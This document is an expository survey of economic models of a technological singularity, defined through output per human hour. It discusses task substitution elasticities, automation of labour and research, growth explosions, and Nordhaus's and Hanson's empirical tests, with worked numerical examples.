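For any elasticity σ other than 1, the formula becomes

Y = (½A^r + ½H^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

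If σ is below 1, r is negative, so A^r falls to zero as A grows and only human work limits output. The ceiling on q is then 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity σ | Ceiling on q |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | none |

Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.9 it is so high that it hardly matters.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study an economy with many tasks and an elasticity of substitution between them below 1. If machines can never do some essential task, production without labour is impossible. But the share of tasks left to people can keep shrinking, which raises the ceiling on output because the same workforce can put more hours into each remaining task. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the share quadruples the ceiling.

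In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100 per cent, yet the same number of people keep working and earn about two-thirds of all income. Output eventually grows by about 2 per cent a year, so q, the goods produced per hour of human labour, doubles every 35 years and is finite at every date.

Aghion and his coauthors also describe limits that would remain under full automation. New ideas may get harder to find, and the laws of physics restrict the efficiency of power plants. These limits could stop output from growing, but a singularity in q does not require output to grow.

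### How weak the weak links are

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity between them at 0.3. They cite a survey of estimates for capital and labour that centres on 0.3, and recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. Computers provide further evidence that the elasticity is below 1. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. That share should have risen if the elasticity were above 1, where Quiggin put it for computation in 2005.

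With an elasticity of 0.3, even perfect machines would add little to total output on their own. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output, and unlimited productivity there would raise the total by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, would raise it by less than a fifth. The gain from cognitive work would be 50 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and output would more than triple with 0.75.

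The effect on q is larger, because this calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged and so ignores the time the displaced workers gain. If they had worked half of all hours, q would rise by a factor of about 2.4 even with an elasticity of 0.3, which is still far from a singularity.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future under three assumptions about the last tasks:

- Machines never master 3 per cent of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.
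- Machines master every task by some date, and growth explodes.
- The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never gets there.

If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and the three paths look the same for about 75 years. Growth statistics might therefore not show in advance whether hours can reach zero. If all machines improved as fast as computers have, income would become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people.

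The estimates of past automation behind these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked a language model which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Based on its answers, the automated share in US business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. If automation was half as fast as this, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

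*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' modest forecasts of AI's effect on growth and AI researchers' much larger ones mainly to different assumptions about weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates a weak link with a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

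Checking the machines' work could be another weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work keeps falling, while the limits of human thought restrict how cheaply people can verify the results. If every good needs a human check and a person can check 1,000 goods an hour, q cannot exceed 1,000. This limit disappears only if machines take over the checking or people accept unchecked goods.

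### Work that the economy no longer needs

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the opposite assumption, that computers will eventually be able to do every task, given enough compute. Compute here means computing power plus the energy and equipment that physical work requires. In his model, people and machines can both contribute to any task, and replacing an hour of human work takes a fixed, finite amount of compute. The total supply of compute, Q, grows without limit but is finite at every date.

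Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth requires either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit. Producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure are probably bottlenecks. He calls all other work supplementary, such as arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work need not rise forever.

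Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of this work, its value would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth spending compute on. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because its value never rises enough to justify the compute.

Once machines can expand every bottleneck, human work just adds to the total. If everyone has the same skills and all work is bottleneck work, output is

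Y = a(Q + mH)

where a is the output from one unit of compute and m is the compute that would replace an hour of human work. With different skills, each has its own m. Supplementary work that stays human adds a further term, which is smaller than the value of the compute that would replace it.

An hour of work saves m units of compute, so the hourly wage is am. Workers in supplementary jobs that stay human earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to replace them. The labour share is mH/(Q + mH), which approaches zero as compute grows. Output per human hour is

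q = a(Q/H + m)

For example, suppose a and m are both 1, people work 100 hours a year, and compute starts at 100 units and doubles every year.

| Year | Output | q | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3,300 | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 102,500 | 1,025 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 104,857,700 | 1,048,577 | 1 | 0.0001% |

Output per human hour rises with compute but is finite at every date as long as people keep working. In Restrepo's model, growth is faster if AI also does research, but it is still exponential. By year 20, output would fall by only about one part in a million if everybody stopped working. Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed" in that world, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

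People have a reason to keep working, because the wage never falls to zero. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. They could withdraw into a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to, so competing employers would have to pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because workers in the separate economy would have to compete with the machines for it.

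Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that some physical tasks may be impossible to automate at any cost. In his example, a cognitive task and a physical task have an elasticity of substitution of 1, people supply a billion hours of labour a year, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years. If they can never do the physical work, people keep half of all income, and q grows by about 10 per cent a year without limit, but does not become infinite at any finite date.

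If the physical task takes a large but finite amount of compute, machines start doing it after about 92 years. Bara then puts the labour share at zero by year 100. Restrepo's formula gives 17 per cent for that year, with people still working all one billion hours. Even a labour share very close to zero would not mean hours had reached zero.

### Choosing whether to work

People may choose to stop working once machines provide enough income. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) model a person who values goods and free time and has some income besides wages. As this other income rises, the person works less, and above a certain level chooses not to work at all.

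Suppose someone could earn 100 goods a year by working every available hour, needs no minimum amount of goods to survive, and values a 1 per cent increase in goods as much as a 1 per cent increase in free time. With no other income, they work half the time. With 50 goods a year from machines, they work a quarter of the time, and with 100 they stop. If the income from machines starts at zero and rises by 10 goods every year, hours fall in a straight line and reach zero in year 10, when q diverges.

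Restrepo's economy could therefore have a dated singularity after all, if people received enough of the income from compute. It would also depend on how people value leisure. Korinek and Juelfs assume that people value the leisure they give up for even the first hour of work. They note that some standard models assume otherwise for mathematical convenience. In those models, people always work a little, however low the wage, so hours would approach zero without reaching it.

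Paid work could also end because competitive wages fall too low to live on. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant when machines can replace a worker for less than the cost of keeping that worker alive. If the cost of replacing a worker starts at $1 billion a year and halves every two years, it takes about 40 years to fall below a subsistence cost of $1,000. In Restrepo's model, cheaper machines alone cannot push wages below subsistence if the limiting wage is above it, because the compute needed to replace an hour of work settles at a positive amount.

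Some people would work even if they didn't need the money, because work can provide structure, company and a sense of purpose. Korinek and Juelfs expect anyone who values these enough to keep working even at a wage of zero. Whether their hours belong in H is unclear. Someone who gardens for pleasure, for example, could hire another person to do the digging, but would then miss the enjoyment of doing it. If such hours count and people never stop working them, q never diverges, however little the work contributes.

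### Jobs reserved for people

Customers may also insist that a human do the work. The Chicago economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending and jobs to move into a "relational sector", where the person providing a good or service is part of what people pay for. His experiments give this some support. According to Fortune (2026), people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good after learning that a random group would be unable to buy it. In follow-up work, this premium fell sharply when AI was involved in making the product, because people thought of AI-made goods as easy to reproduce.

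These experiments measure present tastes, and Korinek and Juelfs explain why these may not be enough to preserve jobs. They use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work given to people because they are human, with priests, judges and lawmakers as possible examples. For these jobs to last, customers must be able to tell people from machines, which might be difficult with a robot priest. Customers must also still prefer people when machines do the job better, and have enough income to pay human workers. Restrepo doubts that this preference would hold in medicine, since few parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. But he too thinks some work, such as hospitality and live performance, might stay human.

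In an interview with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of the economy. The answer matters a great deal for employment, but q stays finite even if such work is only a tiny part. If the only workers left were a million performers who each worked 1,000 hours a year, and world output were $100 trillion a year, q would be $100,000 an hour.

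A legal requirement for a human can have the same effect even if nobody prefers one. If the law required a person to approve every court judgment, H would stay above zero as long as courts issued judgments. If this were the last human job, the singularity would occur when the legislature repealed the requirement.

Laws can also push human hours towards zero. In the example of Restrepo's economy, compute can replace an hour of human work at a cost of one good. If the minimum wage were two goods an hour, firms would have no reason to employ anyone for work that machines can do. Human hours would then reach zero if nobody was self-employed or worked in a job reserved for people.

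### One crowded product or no jobs at all

In Yano and Furukawa's model, frictions can determine whether workers crowd towards one product or all lose their jobs. Firms choose between workers and AI for each product by comparing the wage with the price of AI. AI gets cheaper relative to labour as it multiplies. Without frictions, however, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which keeps the relative wage from ever quite reaching the level at which firms would switch the last product to AI.

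With congestion, the jobs run out. If there are 100 workers and each 1 per cent of the product range has room for two, everyone can have a job until AI has taken over half the range. When a quarter is left there are 50 jobs, and when 1 per cent is left there are two. The paper's closing remarks put the labour singularity, when the last job disappears, in the infinitely distant future, but its abstract and theorem both give a finite date.

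Both outcomes assume that AI can make even the product that most favours human labour at a finite cost. Otherwise, the relative wage could rise forever and the last product might never switch to AI. Under this assumption, the frictionless economy could produce everything without people, yet it still employs all of them. The machines have the same abilities in both versions, so whether q has a singularity depends on how the labour market works.

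### Hours worked and hours needed

An economy can therefore stop needing people while q stays finite. This is a serious problem for a definition of the technological singularity, since reaching zero hours is presumably important because the economy no longer needs people. Growiec and Prettner's definition does not have this problem.

One possible fix is to count only necessary hours, meaning the fewest hours of human work that could produce a required output with the available machines. In the bottleneck economy with an elasticity of 0.5, making 100 goods takes at least 50 hours however much machine work there is, so goods per necessary hour never exceed 2. The result is quite different in the example of Restrepo's economy. The table uses a required output of 200 goods, the amount the economy makes in year 0.

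| Year | Hours worked | q | Necessary hours | Required goods per necessary hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.4 | 58.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.9 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 0 | undefined |

The repaired measure diverges after one year, when machines can make 200 goods by themselves. Ordinary output per hour is only 3 at that point.

But the date depends on the output required. Matching actual output always takes all 100 hours, because each adds one good. Machines alone can produce 99 per cent of actual output after about 6.6 years, and 99.9999 per cent after about 20. Someone has to decide how much output can be lost before people count as needed, and which goods to require, since concerts by human musicians will always take human hours. Restrepo's distinction suggests requiring only bottleneck work, but he says the boundary depends on what people will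 want in the future.

Necessary hours are also much harder to observe. Payrolls and surveys record the hours people work, but finding the necessary hours means working out what would happen if people stopped working.

One cannot tell from wages whether human hours would ever reach zero. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which someone has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Nothing gets made without that person, but extra workers would add very little, so competition for the job could push the wage below subsistence. In Restrepo's model, workers may earn more than before AI, even though production hardly depends on them.

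The number of jobs can be misleading too. If machines can do 99 per cent of tasks and a job combines 20 tasks picked at random, there is an 18 per cent chance that the job includes at least one task that only people can do. Somebody might hold that job full-time even though only a few minutes of the work needs a person. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* finds that, near full automation, total labour income and the number of human-filled jobs shrink at the same rate, so the remaining jobs could still pay well.

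The direct test would be for everyone to stop working, but a week-long general strike would mostly show how long stockpiled goods last. Everyone would have to stop for years to find out whether machines could replace themselves, and the hours actually worked would then be zero as well.

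## How output per hour and economic growth come apart

Even if human hours did reach zero, output would not have to grow rapidly. The growth rate of output per hour, q, is the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of hours, so q can rise sharply because output does or because hours fall sharply. The proposal concerns the fall in hours, while most economic models of a singularity concern rapid growth in output, and either can happen without the other.

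### An economy run by machines alone

The simplest economy without labour has the production function

Y = AK

where K is the number of machines and A is what each of them makes in a year. Assume that a unit of output can serve either as something to consume or as a new machine. Then A is also the number of copies a machine could make of itself in a year, which is how Trammell and Korinek interpret it. If the owners invest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out every year, the number of machines changes by sAK − dK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate, sA − d.

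With s = 0.3, A = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles about every seven years. A century later it is still growing at the same rate, even though output per human hour has been undefined since the last person stopped working.

The economy may not grow at all. If the owners invest only 10 per cent of output and consume the rest, the new machines just replace the worn-out ones. If they invest 5 per cent, the economy shrinks by 2.5 per cent a year.

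The end of labour can itself slow growth. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines and people are perfect substitutes, so output is AK + BH, where B is what a person makes in an hour. Suppose 200 machines make 100 goods a year and people make another 10. If hours stay the same and the other numbers are as before, output is 110 and grows by 10.5 per cent a year. If everyone then stops working, the singularity in q occurs, but output falls by 9 per cent to 100 and growth slows to 10 per cent.

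### Von Neumann's growth model

John von Neumann, whose conversation with Ulam brought the word "singularity" into the discussion of technology, also modelled an economy that labour does not limit. He first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) describes production as a list of processes, each of which takes one period, uses up some goods and yields others. The model removes the usual limits on growth by assuming that natural factors of production, including labour, "can be expanded in unlimited quantities", and that people reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life.

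Von Neumann proved that there is a state in which the economy expands without changing its proportions, so that every quantity grows by the same factor α in each period. He also proved that α has only one possible value, which depends entirely on the available processes. α also equals the interest factor, which is 1 plus the rate of interest.

For example, suppose a machine digs 2 tonnes of ore in a year and then wears out, and a tonne of ore yields 0.605 machines a year later. An economy that starts with 55 machines and 100 tonnes of ore has 60.5 machines and 110 tonnes after a year, so α is 1.1. No other mix of machines and ore can keep growing faster.

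Von Neumann assumed no technical progress (Zalai, 2004, *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*), so the growth rate in this model stays constant once the economy reaches its equilibrium proportions. He also noted that α could be less than 1 if the available processes were unproductive. The economy would then shrink despite unlimited labour.

In his model, what workers eat and wear counts as an input to the processes they work in, much like fuel, so the equations are the same for a worker and a machine that uses up the same goods. In an economy with an α of 1.1, output grows by 10 per cent a year. If people do the work, the workforce grows at the same rate and q is constant. If machines with the same needs replace the people, output still grows by 10 per cent a year, but H is zero and q is undefined.

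### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, or finite-time singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The function 2^(t²) is an example of Type I, and 1/(1 − t) is an example of Type II. Aghion and colleagues think that Vinge was predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I, but both men described exponential growth, which is neither.

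The machine economy has a Type I explosion if its machines keep improving. If A grows at rate g, output grows at rate g + sA − d, which rises with A. The table compares machines that never improve with machines that improve by 2 per cent a year. Output starts at 1 in both cases.

| Year | Growth, A constant | Output, A constant | Growth, A rising | Output, A rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 12% | 1 |
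| 25 | 10% | 12 | 22% | 61 |
| 50 | 10% | 148 | 38% | 88,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 22,000 | 108% | 32 billion billion |

The improvement has to continue without limit. If A levelled off at 2, growth would level off at 55 per cent a year, which would be extremely fast but still exponential.

For a Type II explosion, Aghion and colleagues turn to research. In one of their examples, people make all the goods, so Y = AH, where A now stands for the stock of ideas. Machines do all the research, and new ideas arrive at the rate

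dA/dt = KA^φ

The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, they make the search easier. Ideas raise output, saved output is turned into machines, and the machines find more ideas. With this feedback loop, output becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is positive, grows exponentially if φ is zero, and grows more and more slowly if φ is negative.

A negative φ is quite possible. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where a better fisherman does not change what is in the pond. But people also spend a growing share of their careers learning what others have already discovered, and AI might not have to.

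When φ is 1 and machines do not wear out, the equations have a simple solution for suitable starting values. If output per hour starts at 1 and initially grows at 20 per cent a year, it equals 100/(10 − t)² after t years and becomes infinite in year 10. People work 100 hours a year throughout, and their labour remains as essential as ever right up to year 10, since output would fall to zero if they stopped.

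In this economy q diverges as well, because Y becomes infinite while H stays the same. A definition based on the divergence of q would therefore count this as a technological singularity, even though nobody has stopped working. A definition meant to capture the end of human labour must also require that H goes to zero.

Output can also become infinite while q stays finite. Trammell and Korinek mention a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 to explain population growth over the past million years. More people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. In a simple version, everyone works the same hours and produces just enough to live on. The model is roughly von Foerster's population equation with an economic explanation. The table compares it with the economy in which machines do the research.

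| Year | Output, machines do research | Hours | q | Output, population grows | Hours | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 4 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | undefined | 100 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

In the economy with a growing population, q stays at 1 until year 10, so an observer who recorded only q would see no growth before then.

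### How strong the feedback has to be

Output can diverge without machines taking over every task if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. The condition is easiest to see by tracing a small increase in the number of machines around the loop.

Let α now stand for the percentage by which output rises when there are 1 per cent more machines, with technology unchanged. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent. If machines do all the research, 1 per cent more machines raise output by α per cent directly and by another r per cent through better technology. People save part of the extra output, so the number of machines eventually rises by α + r per cent. If

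α + r > 1

each trip round the loop adds more than the last, and growth explodes. If machines do only a share b of research tasks, br takes the place of r.

Trammell and Korinek collect widely varying estimates of r. The last column gives the α that an explosion would require if machines did all the research.

| What the estimate covers | r | α needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | above 0.67 |
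| Whole economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 | above 0.4 |
| Efficiency of software | above 1 | any |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | any |

Today α is about 0.33, so neither estimate for the whole economy implies an explosion, though the second comes close. The estimates for semiconductors and software both leave out any help from research elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information from the real economy, such as what workers learn on the job. Even many virtual researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the world to supply it.

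Below the threshold, automated research could still bring a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. That is about as many as there are human researchers now, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

The September 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey compares what happens when machines take over production, research or both.

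- **Production only.** Growth speeds up dramatically. If machines keep improving, there is a Type I explosion, unless a scarce resource such as land holds output back. Suppose land earns 5 per cent of income and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. Full automation of production then raises the growth rate from about 1.5 to 20 per cent a year, where it stays.
- **Research only.** If machines cannot easily replace people in production, more machines add little to output directly, and an explosion requires r to be above 1. With r at 1/3 and a population that grows by 1 per cent a year, the long-run growth rate of technology rises only from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent.
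- **Both.** Since output is now proportional to the number of machines, α is 1 and any positive r gives a Type II explosion. Even if land keeps α at 0.95, r only has to exceed 0.05.

The last result has exceptions. If experiments have to follow one another, extra researchers may not be able to raise technological progress above some maximum rate, and the explosion is only of Type I. Commercial incentives could also limit growth. Firms pay for research because an invention earns them a temporary monopoly. If the next invention follows immediately, the monopoly ends before they earn anything, so they stop paying. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, speeding up one stage of research with AI can reduce growth for this reason.

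A count of all human hours includes research, most of which Dmitriev's method leaves out. If that count falls to zero, either machines do the research or nobody does, and the economy could grow in any of three ways. With no research, the machine economy grows by 10 per cent a year forever. If machines do research at a limited pace, the result is a Type I explosion. If their research speeds up with the number of machines, the result is a Type II.

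*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of sectors. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. A sector whose own feedback is too weak to cause explosive growth can therefore still take part in it.

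In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if tasks are automated fast enough. People would still do most of the work in the other sectors while output grew towards infinity. The six-year figure is uncertain because Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as simple and estimates of the returns to research differ widely.

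### Four combinations

Output per human hour can be finite or infinite, and growth can be ordinary or explosive, which makes four combinations.

| | Ordinary growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| **q finite** | Most people work, and AI speeds up growth | Population and output feed each other until both become infinite |
| **q infinite or undefined** | Machines that never improve do all the work | Machines do all the work and keep improving |

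Economic growth can be very fast while q remains finite. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The US economy then grows by 15 per cent a year, 1.5 times as fast as the machine economy with an A of 0.5. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but most people still have jobs and labour earns 45 per cent of income. Korinek and colleagues note that their model cannot generate a singularity, partly because physical tasks continue to hold back research.

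Growth can be explosive while q stays finite, even without a population explosion. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, while consumer goods need both machines and people. The output of consumer goods is proportional to M^α·H^(1−α), where M is the number of machines used to make them. If α is 0.5 and the number of machines grows by 10 per cent a year, consumption grows by about 5 per cent a year. If machines also get better at building machines, both growth rates rise without limit. People work the same hours as before and earn a constant share of what consumers spend. This is a Type I explosion, but consumer goods per hour of work are finite at every date.

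An explosion in intelligence is also possible, and it is distinct from changes in output or hours. In another example by Aghion and colleagues, a self-improving AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks in a finite time. Output can remain finite if it also depends on physical tasks that thinking cannot speed up enough. If those tasks need human labour, q remains finite too.

The bottom right of the table needs careful reading because it includes economies that have almost nothing in common from a worker's point of view. The economy where machines do the research and people make the goods belongs there because its q becomes infinite and its growth is explosive, but so do economies in which nobody works.

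### Zero hours without any progress

Even adding the condition that hours reach zero does not guarantee that technology has advanced. Suppose 100 islanders live on wild fruit they pick themselves. If H counts only paid work, it has always been zero there, so output per hour is undefined. This case is easy to exclude by applying the same test as for housework. Picking fruit counts as labour because an islander could pay someone else to do it.

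Fruit that nobody picks is a harder case. If Y includes everything nature produces, then forests had positive output with zero human hours long before humans existed, and the world would count as having been in a singularity for most of its history. Y should therefore include only goods that come from human work or from machines that people or other machines have built.

Valuing goods at market prices would also keep surplus fruit from adding to output, because in von Neumann's model any good produced in excess has a price of zero. But the same rule would assign no value to the output of machines that made more of everything than anyone wanted. Output per hour would then be zero divided by zero in exactly the case the proposal is meant to capture. This is another reason to apply the floor to physical quantities.

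People can also stop working because they live on rents. Suppose foreign crews start paying the islanders 1,000 crates of food a year for the right to fish in their waters, and the islanders stop picking fruit. The boats and nets have not improved. The islanders now work zero hours, but a worldwide count includes the crews' hours, so q is finite. Humanity as a whole can live on rents only if machines produce what the rents buy or people use up old stocks.

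Human extinction is harder to exclude, because hours worked would be zero even when counted worldwide. If everyone died tonight, some wind turbines would go on generating electricity until they broke down. Output per human hour would become undefined overnight, although no machine had improved. The requirement that machines replace themselves excludes the turbines, but not an economy of self-replicating machines, which could grow by 10 per cent a year even with nobody alive to consume anything.

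If production stops as well, q becomes 0/0, which is undefined. As output and hours approach zero, q levels off at 2 in the earlier economy with an elasticity of 0.5, diverges in the one with an elasticity of 1, and falls to zero if output is H². All three economies end up with no output and no workers, so the behaviour of q reflects only how fast output fell relative to hours.

### A minimum for every living person

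A natural fix is to require a minimum output per living person as well as zero hours of human labour. The table shows how economies with no human labour fare against a minimum of 10 goods per person a year. Machines are the only source of goods in every case except the wild fruit.

| Case | People | Output | Output per person | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines support everyone | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
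| One owner gets everything | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| All output goes into new machines | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Nine-tenths of the population has died | 10 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Wild fruit falls into people's hands | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Everyone has died, machines continue | 0 | 1,000 | undefined | Depends on the wording |
| Everyone is alive, production has stopped | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |

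If humans went extinct, the statement "every living person has at least 10 goods" would be true because there would be no living people. The inequality Y ≥ 10N, where N is the number of people, would also hold. To exclude extinction, the definition would have to require explicitly that N is above zero, though a single survivor would meet that requirement.

The minimum also allows several economies that hardly anyone would regard as a technological success. An average doesn't measure distribution, so one owner could take everything while the other 99 people starved. High output doesn't guarantee high consumption either. Von Neumann's economy reinvests everything beyond the necessities of life, and an economy without workers might not count even those necessities as an input.

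A stricter version would require every person to consume at least 10 goods a year, and the population to stay at or above its level when people stopped working. This would exclude the sole owner and the economy that builds only machines. It would also exclude the economy whose population has already collapsed, but only if the definition uses the population before the collapse as its starting point. Counting only manufactured goods would exclude the fruit.

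Choosing the minimum is still a problem, because the mathematics of q doesn't help to set it. If the minimum is barely enough to live on, a poor and stagnant economy could qualify as long as its machines did the work. If it is the average consumption of a rich country today, an economy that freed everyone from work at half that standard would not qualify, even though its output per human hour would also be undefined.

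## Tests and thresholds that need no infinity

If the definition requires choosing a minimum for output anyway, an observable threshold may be simpler than an infinity. Economists and futurists have proposed thresholds for the growth rate, for the time the economy takes to double, and for the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. All of these can be checked while people are still working.

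### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus offers the most detailed set of tests and defines an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year. He circulated the tests as a working paper in September 2015, revised them in January 2017 and published them in a journal in 2021.

The revised version, Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, starts from a growth model with two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning things like computers and software. In the main simulation, the workforce is constant, technical progress makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital earns a growing share of income. As that share approaches 100 per cent, the growth rate of output approaches

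g = h + sY/K

where h is the 10 per cent of technical progress, s the share of output that people save, and Y/K the output per unit of capital. Y/K itself grows at rate h, so g rises without limit. Output is still finite at every date, which makes this a Type I explosion. Growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. Wages rise by 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income is by then tiny. The whole workforce is still employed, so hours worked give no sign that anything has happened.

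Nordhaus derives predictions from the model and compares them with US data.

| Prediction | Data | Finding | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | None given |
| Productivity growth rises | 1890–2014 | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None given |
| Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015 | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | 100 years, give or take 20 |
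| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Since 1960 | Ratio fell slowly, then levelled off | Negative | None given |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 1960–2012 | Rising, but from a low level | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Unmeasured progress shows up outside information technology | Up to 2014 | No broad acceleration | Negative | None given |

The first test matters most, because the model has no singularity if the elasticity is below 1. Nordhaus says the data provide weak evidence on it, if any. He finds signs that information capital replaces other inputs more easily than capital in general does, but this may have stopped being true for equipment after 2000.

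Nordhaus regards rising productivity growth as the central prediction but weak evidence, since productivity could speed up for many other reasons. The sixth test addresses the complaint that statisticians miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them would seem to get more output from the same measured inputs, but he does not find this.

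The distances for the two positive tests are extrapolations. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If the trend since 2000 continues, the US share would reach 80 per cent around 2100. Nordhaus warns that his figure for capital's share covers all income other than pay, including depreciation, royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, and that nobody understands well why it has risen.

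Nordhaus also tests for rapid growth from the demand side, using the same kind of elasticity as Quiggin. Across 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 per cent a year. A group of six digital and communications categories gained share as their prices fell. But Nordhaus shows that even very elastic demand could only raise growth to the rate of the fastest-growing sector, so it could not produce an explosion.

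### What changed between versions

The 2015 working paper had a slightly different list. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises the paper's six tests, two of which were later dropped. One was that capital goods should become very cheap, but outside computing their prices were falling slowly. The other was that wage growth should speed up, but it was slowing. The 2017 version replaced these with the elasticity test and the check for mismeasurement. Both versions had two positive results, for capital's share and information capital.

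The journal article *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) reached the same overall verdict. Its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warnings. Much of the evidence was already old. In the archive *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the file on capital stocks dates from June 2014 and the newest data file from September 2019. The negative verdict therefore does not account for the large language models of the 2020s.

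One commenter on the forum post objects that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change. Another accepts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but would still give it a meaningful probability. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes, and that the best estimates contradict four of its six predictions. Those failures are evidence against an approach as gradual as the one in the model, but much weaker evidence against a sudden change, because the data before it would look ordinary.

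### Doubling times and world growth

Hanson expects that kind of change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and looks for past examples in how long humanity's output or population took to double. Doubling took about 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 900 years among farmers, and about 15 years in the industrial economy. Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250 and industry by a factor of 60. By this definition, two singularities have already happened, and people kept working through both.

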